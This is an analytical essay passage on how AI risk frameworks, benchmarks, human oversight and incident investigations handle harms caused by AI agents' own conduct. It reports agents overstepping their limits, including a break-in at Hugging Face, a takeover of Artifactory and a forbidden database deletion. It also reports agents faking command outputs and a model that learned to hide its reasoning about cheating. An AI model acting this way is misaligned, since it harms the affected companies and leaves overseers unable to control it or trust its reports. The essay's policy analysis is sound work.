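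The earlier edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the wording matters. The coders attributed 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI and 15% to humans, but for security vulnerabilities they attributed 6% to AI and 77% to humans. Yet in both cases people typically build a flawed system and the flaw causes harm later. The edition describes unequal performance across groups as a result of design decisions and biased training data, but the coders attributed 56% of the entries under that heading to AI.

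The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to classify. The outcome was intentional if the agents caused it, since they expected to get in, but unintentional if OpenAI's staff did. The timing is also unclear, because the research model never went on sale but attacked a real company.

These codes can affect what regulators do. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. A separate backup, the cheapest protection for PocketOS, does not clearly fit under either. Slattery and colleagues concede that dividing risks into human-caused and AI-caused is a simplification, because many risks come from both together.

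The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about real incidents, lists the MIT codes among its classifications. It describes the entity code as recording who or what is "responsible for the risk", but MIT's own definition mentions only cause. A reader could easily mistake a count of incidents caused by AI for a count of incidents in which nobody was at fault.

### Loss of control in official documents

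The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review by more than 100 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report therefore gives a model's own conduct a separate entry but classes it as a malfunction, a term that poorly describes an agent that understands a rule and breaks it.

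The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more practical force because companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most capable models names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But most of the possible origins it lists, such as misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals changed, concern the model itself.

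Under the Code, signatories also have to consider a model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", which include access to tools and the level of human oversight. One of the propensities is "lawlessness", meaning that the model acts without reasonable regard for duties the law would impose on a person in a similar position. This definition is close to the substitution test. A company that follows the Code has to study both the model and its setting, though the list gives no method for weighing one against the other.

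The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Assembly's committee analysis sets out the definition of a catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

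- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engage in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the middle item too broadly, as criminal conduct or a cyberattack. That would include arson, which the law doesn't list. Whether an act falls under the item also depends on whether anyone was supervising, not on who chose the action. If a terrorist orders an agent to attack a power grid and then walks away, that counts as much as an attack nobody ordered. The item about evading control comes closer to a category for a model's own decisions.

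"Materially contribute" is a better causal standard than the MIT entity code because a model can meet it without being the main cause. California recognises a model's conduct as a source of danger without excusing anyone, since its AB 316 rules out a model's autonomy as a defence.

The July break-in fits these definitions to different degrees.

| Document | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|
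| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Not fully, since OpenAI could stop the agents once it decided to |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, since OpenAI failed to direct the agents reliably, though it could shut them down |
| SB 53 | The conduct fits, but the known damage was far below the threshold |

Even so, SB 53 bears on incidents of this kind because it requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. If the law didn't include internal models, a developer could have left out a model it never intended to release, which is the kind that did most of the damage in July.

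### Upstream and downstream safety

Even when a risk is on a list, developers still have to decide what to examine. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two traditions. Upstream safety examines the model before anyone has chosen a use for it, mainly by testing what it can do and asking experts to look for weaknesses. Downstream safety, the older tradition, examines a finished product where people will use it.

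They give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit its force and ensure the control software is sound. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach and switch it back on from a safe distance. Testing the robot alone would not show which precautions each workplace needs.

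Engineers sometimes try to certify a part without knowing where it will go. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might put one on each wheel, or one at the back and one on each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. The analyst has to work through all these arrangements, which is harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

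They argue that a capability such as acquiring computing resources is not yet a hazard from the downstream perspective. A model might use the extra resources to attack somebody, look for signs of cancer or draw cats. This argument is sound for capabilities but applies less well to propensities. A tendency to ignore explicit prohibitions is undesirable in nearly every use, though the damage varies.

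People who take a sociotechnical approach to risk go further than the downstream tradition. They start with a harm that has happened or plausibly could, map the people, rules and technology that together produce it, and only then decide where to intervene. They object to starting with a model's capability and reasoning forward to a disaster, because people who do that tend to find remedies in the model. They also want to involve outsiders, because a company's own experts may not know how customers use its product or what would hurt them. For example, a chatbot's safety training can become less effective in long conversations, which a test of single questions would miss.

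The two traditions could supply each other with information. Suppose a developer publishes a finding that its model attempts a forbidden deletion in 0.2% of tasks. A company that runs 5,000 tasks a year should then expect about 10 attempts. If its permission system blocks 95% of them, it can expect one successful deletion every two years, and it can decide whether to pay for a better barrier. The developer couldn't have made this calculation because it doesn't know the company's permissions. The company couldn't have made it without the 0.2%. (The figures are invented, and the rate might change in the company's setting.)

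Downstream engineers look for common mode failures, in which several protections fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues also suggest that the same analysis could help developers judge how strong a model's guardrails are. It would apply directly to the three barriers that shared a weakness.

### What the existing tests leave out

Rules that call for tests of a model's conduct depend on such tests existing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 sets of safety tests for agents and found that they disproportionately cover dangers from outside, such as a user who asks for something harmful or a web page that contains hidden instructions. Fewer tests cover what an agent does when nobody is attacking it.

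They also ran 12 models through four of the test sets and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. A model that ranks as the safest on one test may therefore do badly on another.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants a single safety score for each model, and it fits the two conflicting rankings of GPT-6 Astra. It is less of a problem for propensity testing in general, because the four test sets covered three different kinds of risk, and there is no strong reason why a model that resists hidden instructions should also avoid cheating on its tasks. Repeating the comparison with several tests of the same propensity would show whether the models behave inconsistently or the tests just measure different things.

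### Does human oversight work?

Those who favour managing the whole deployment often recommend that a person oversee the system. This oversight matters legally under SB 53, because the middle item on its list covers autonomous conduct only if there was no "meaningful" oversight. But someone who approves whatever appears on the screen oversees the system only in name.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because an agency can point to the official who is supposed to catch its errors. Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that its proposed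 oversight works, and let the public review both.

The evidence on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, supports his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans one at a time, alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

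Harmful requests are harder to spot when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is harmful, an engineer who sees 40 requests a day will meet a harmful one about every 25 working days, after approving nearly 1,000 harmless ones.

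In March 2026 Anthropic, which sells the agent Claude Code, reported that users approve 93% of its permission prompts. They could be approving without reading, or they could be reading carefully and finding that most requests are sensible. To find out, a company could plant harmless fake requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

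Many users stop looking at individual requests. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. That may be a sensible use of attention on a long programming task, but it may be too slow to prevent a data loss like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

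Anthropic responded to the 93% figure by having another Claude model review the riskier actions. It reported that this reviewer missed about 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Unlike a human reviewer, a model doesn't get bored, but one from the same family as the agent may miss the same problems.

This evidence is compatible with the component view, whose better-informed defenders have warned about inattentive supervisors for decades. In Leveson's method, an engineer who approves everything is a controller who gives unsafe commands. But the evidence does weaken the case for human approval, a popular remedy, and it makes the model's own behaviour more important, because a tired reviewer will often approve a forbidden request. A company would do better to reserve human approval for a few irreversible actions and make the reviewer do something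 that requires attention, such as typing the name of the database the agent is about to delete.

### What investigators would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from development and stay the same across uses, such as training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors belong to the particular use, including the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and they come last in the chain of causes. Investigators need records that most companies don't publish.

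This arrangement avoids the MIT repository's problem because one incident can have causes in all three groups. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them. The hidden text is a contextual factor and the failure to screen it is a system factor, so the developer can improve the screening while the user blocks the site. Ezell and colleagues admit that the boundary is sometimes unclear, since a badly chosen reward is part of the system but also encodes the task. They recommend putting each cause in whichever group helps people find a remedy.

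METR's proposal after the July break-in puts more emphasis on the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

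METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The researchers who went into OpenAI after the break-in had much less access than this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Wijk and colleagues' report praised their work but blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, and a law to compel companies that refuse.

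The questions METR lists are mostly about why the agents acted as they did. Answering them would not necessarily show why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why the leaders responsible for incidents had not heard of the message board. To separate the model's contribution from that of its setting, an investigator needs records of both the agents and the people around them.

| Record | What it can reveal about the model | What it can reveal about the setting |
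|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent received, including summaries and error messages | It broke a rule that was in front of it | The rule was missing, or the information was wrong |
| The exact model version, in a form investigators can run | It repeats the act far more often than other models from the same starting point | Most models do the same |
| Training records | Training rewarded similar acts | Similar acts were rare until this deployment |
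| Permissions and tool settings at the time | It went looking for a way round them | They allowed the act without any check |
| Alerts, staff messages and interviews | Staff had seen the same behaviour elsewhere | Staff knew and carried on, or had no way to know |

The saved model is probably the record companies are most likely to lose. Developers replace models every few months, and after an accident they have good reason to withdraw the one involved. If they don't keep a copy that investigators can run in a sealed environment, nobody can replay the decision as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and people disputing its cause may have only transcripts to read.

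Transcripts can contain customers' private information, so investigators may need confidential access. Transcripts can also be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and it learned to hide the behaviour. Some of the OpenAI agents had practised faking command outputs, so at least one copy of the log should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

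Ezell and colleagues note that the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice asked for the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause, but did not explain how to conduct one. The final Code also asks for a root-cause analysis, including the model's relevant outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. These items cover most of the first row of the table and part of the fourth, though the company still writes the analysis itself.

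### Too many categories or too few

In 2021, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was planning its framework for AI risk, Andrew Grotto and two colleagues recommended a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend the risks of other technology. Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) reports Grotto's argument that a separate framework would complicate matters unnecessarily, because AI systems will work alongside and inside older systems. He thought people should first find out where the existing frameworks fall short.

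He was writing before language-model agents were in common use, but his practical worry still applies. If a company has one team for security and another for misalignment, each may assume that the other is dealing with an alert. Managers may also focus on unusual model behaviour and leave backups stored alongside the live data.

Leaving out a category that people need creates a different problem, because they may miss a question it would have prompted. OpenAI's responders handled the takeover of Artifactory as an ordinary security problem, so their procedure gave them no particular reason to ask whether the same agents would look for another vulnerability.

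In the booking company example, retraining the model cost its developer $5 million and saved 10,000 customers $300 million altogether. On these rough figures, if testing for forbidden deletions costs $2 million a year, it is worth doing when it has more than about a 0.7% chance of finding a problem that retraining would fix. But if news of the tests makes 1% of the customers complacent and they skip the separate backup, those 100 companies lose a net $55,000 each a year on average, or $5.5 million altogether. The chance of finding a problem then has to be more than about 2.5%.

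That is still a low bar for a developer, given what tests have found in 2026. But for a single customer such as the booking company, the 3,000 runs needed to rule out a 0.1% rate would cost $60,000 at $20 each, as much as its whole expected yearly loss from deletions. It should spend the money on backups and permissions and ask the developer for test results. Requiring every business to test its models' propensities would probably be a waste, but requiring this only of developers could be well worth the cost.

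People are also more likely to notice an unnecessary category than a missing one. If a developer tested several generations of models and investigators never found a problem that a permissions review would not have prevented just as easily, the developer could reasonably stop testing. Without the category, staff file each incident under security or user error, so nobody reading the records has a reason to start testing.
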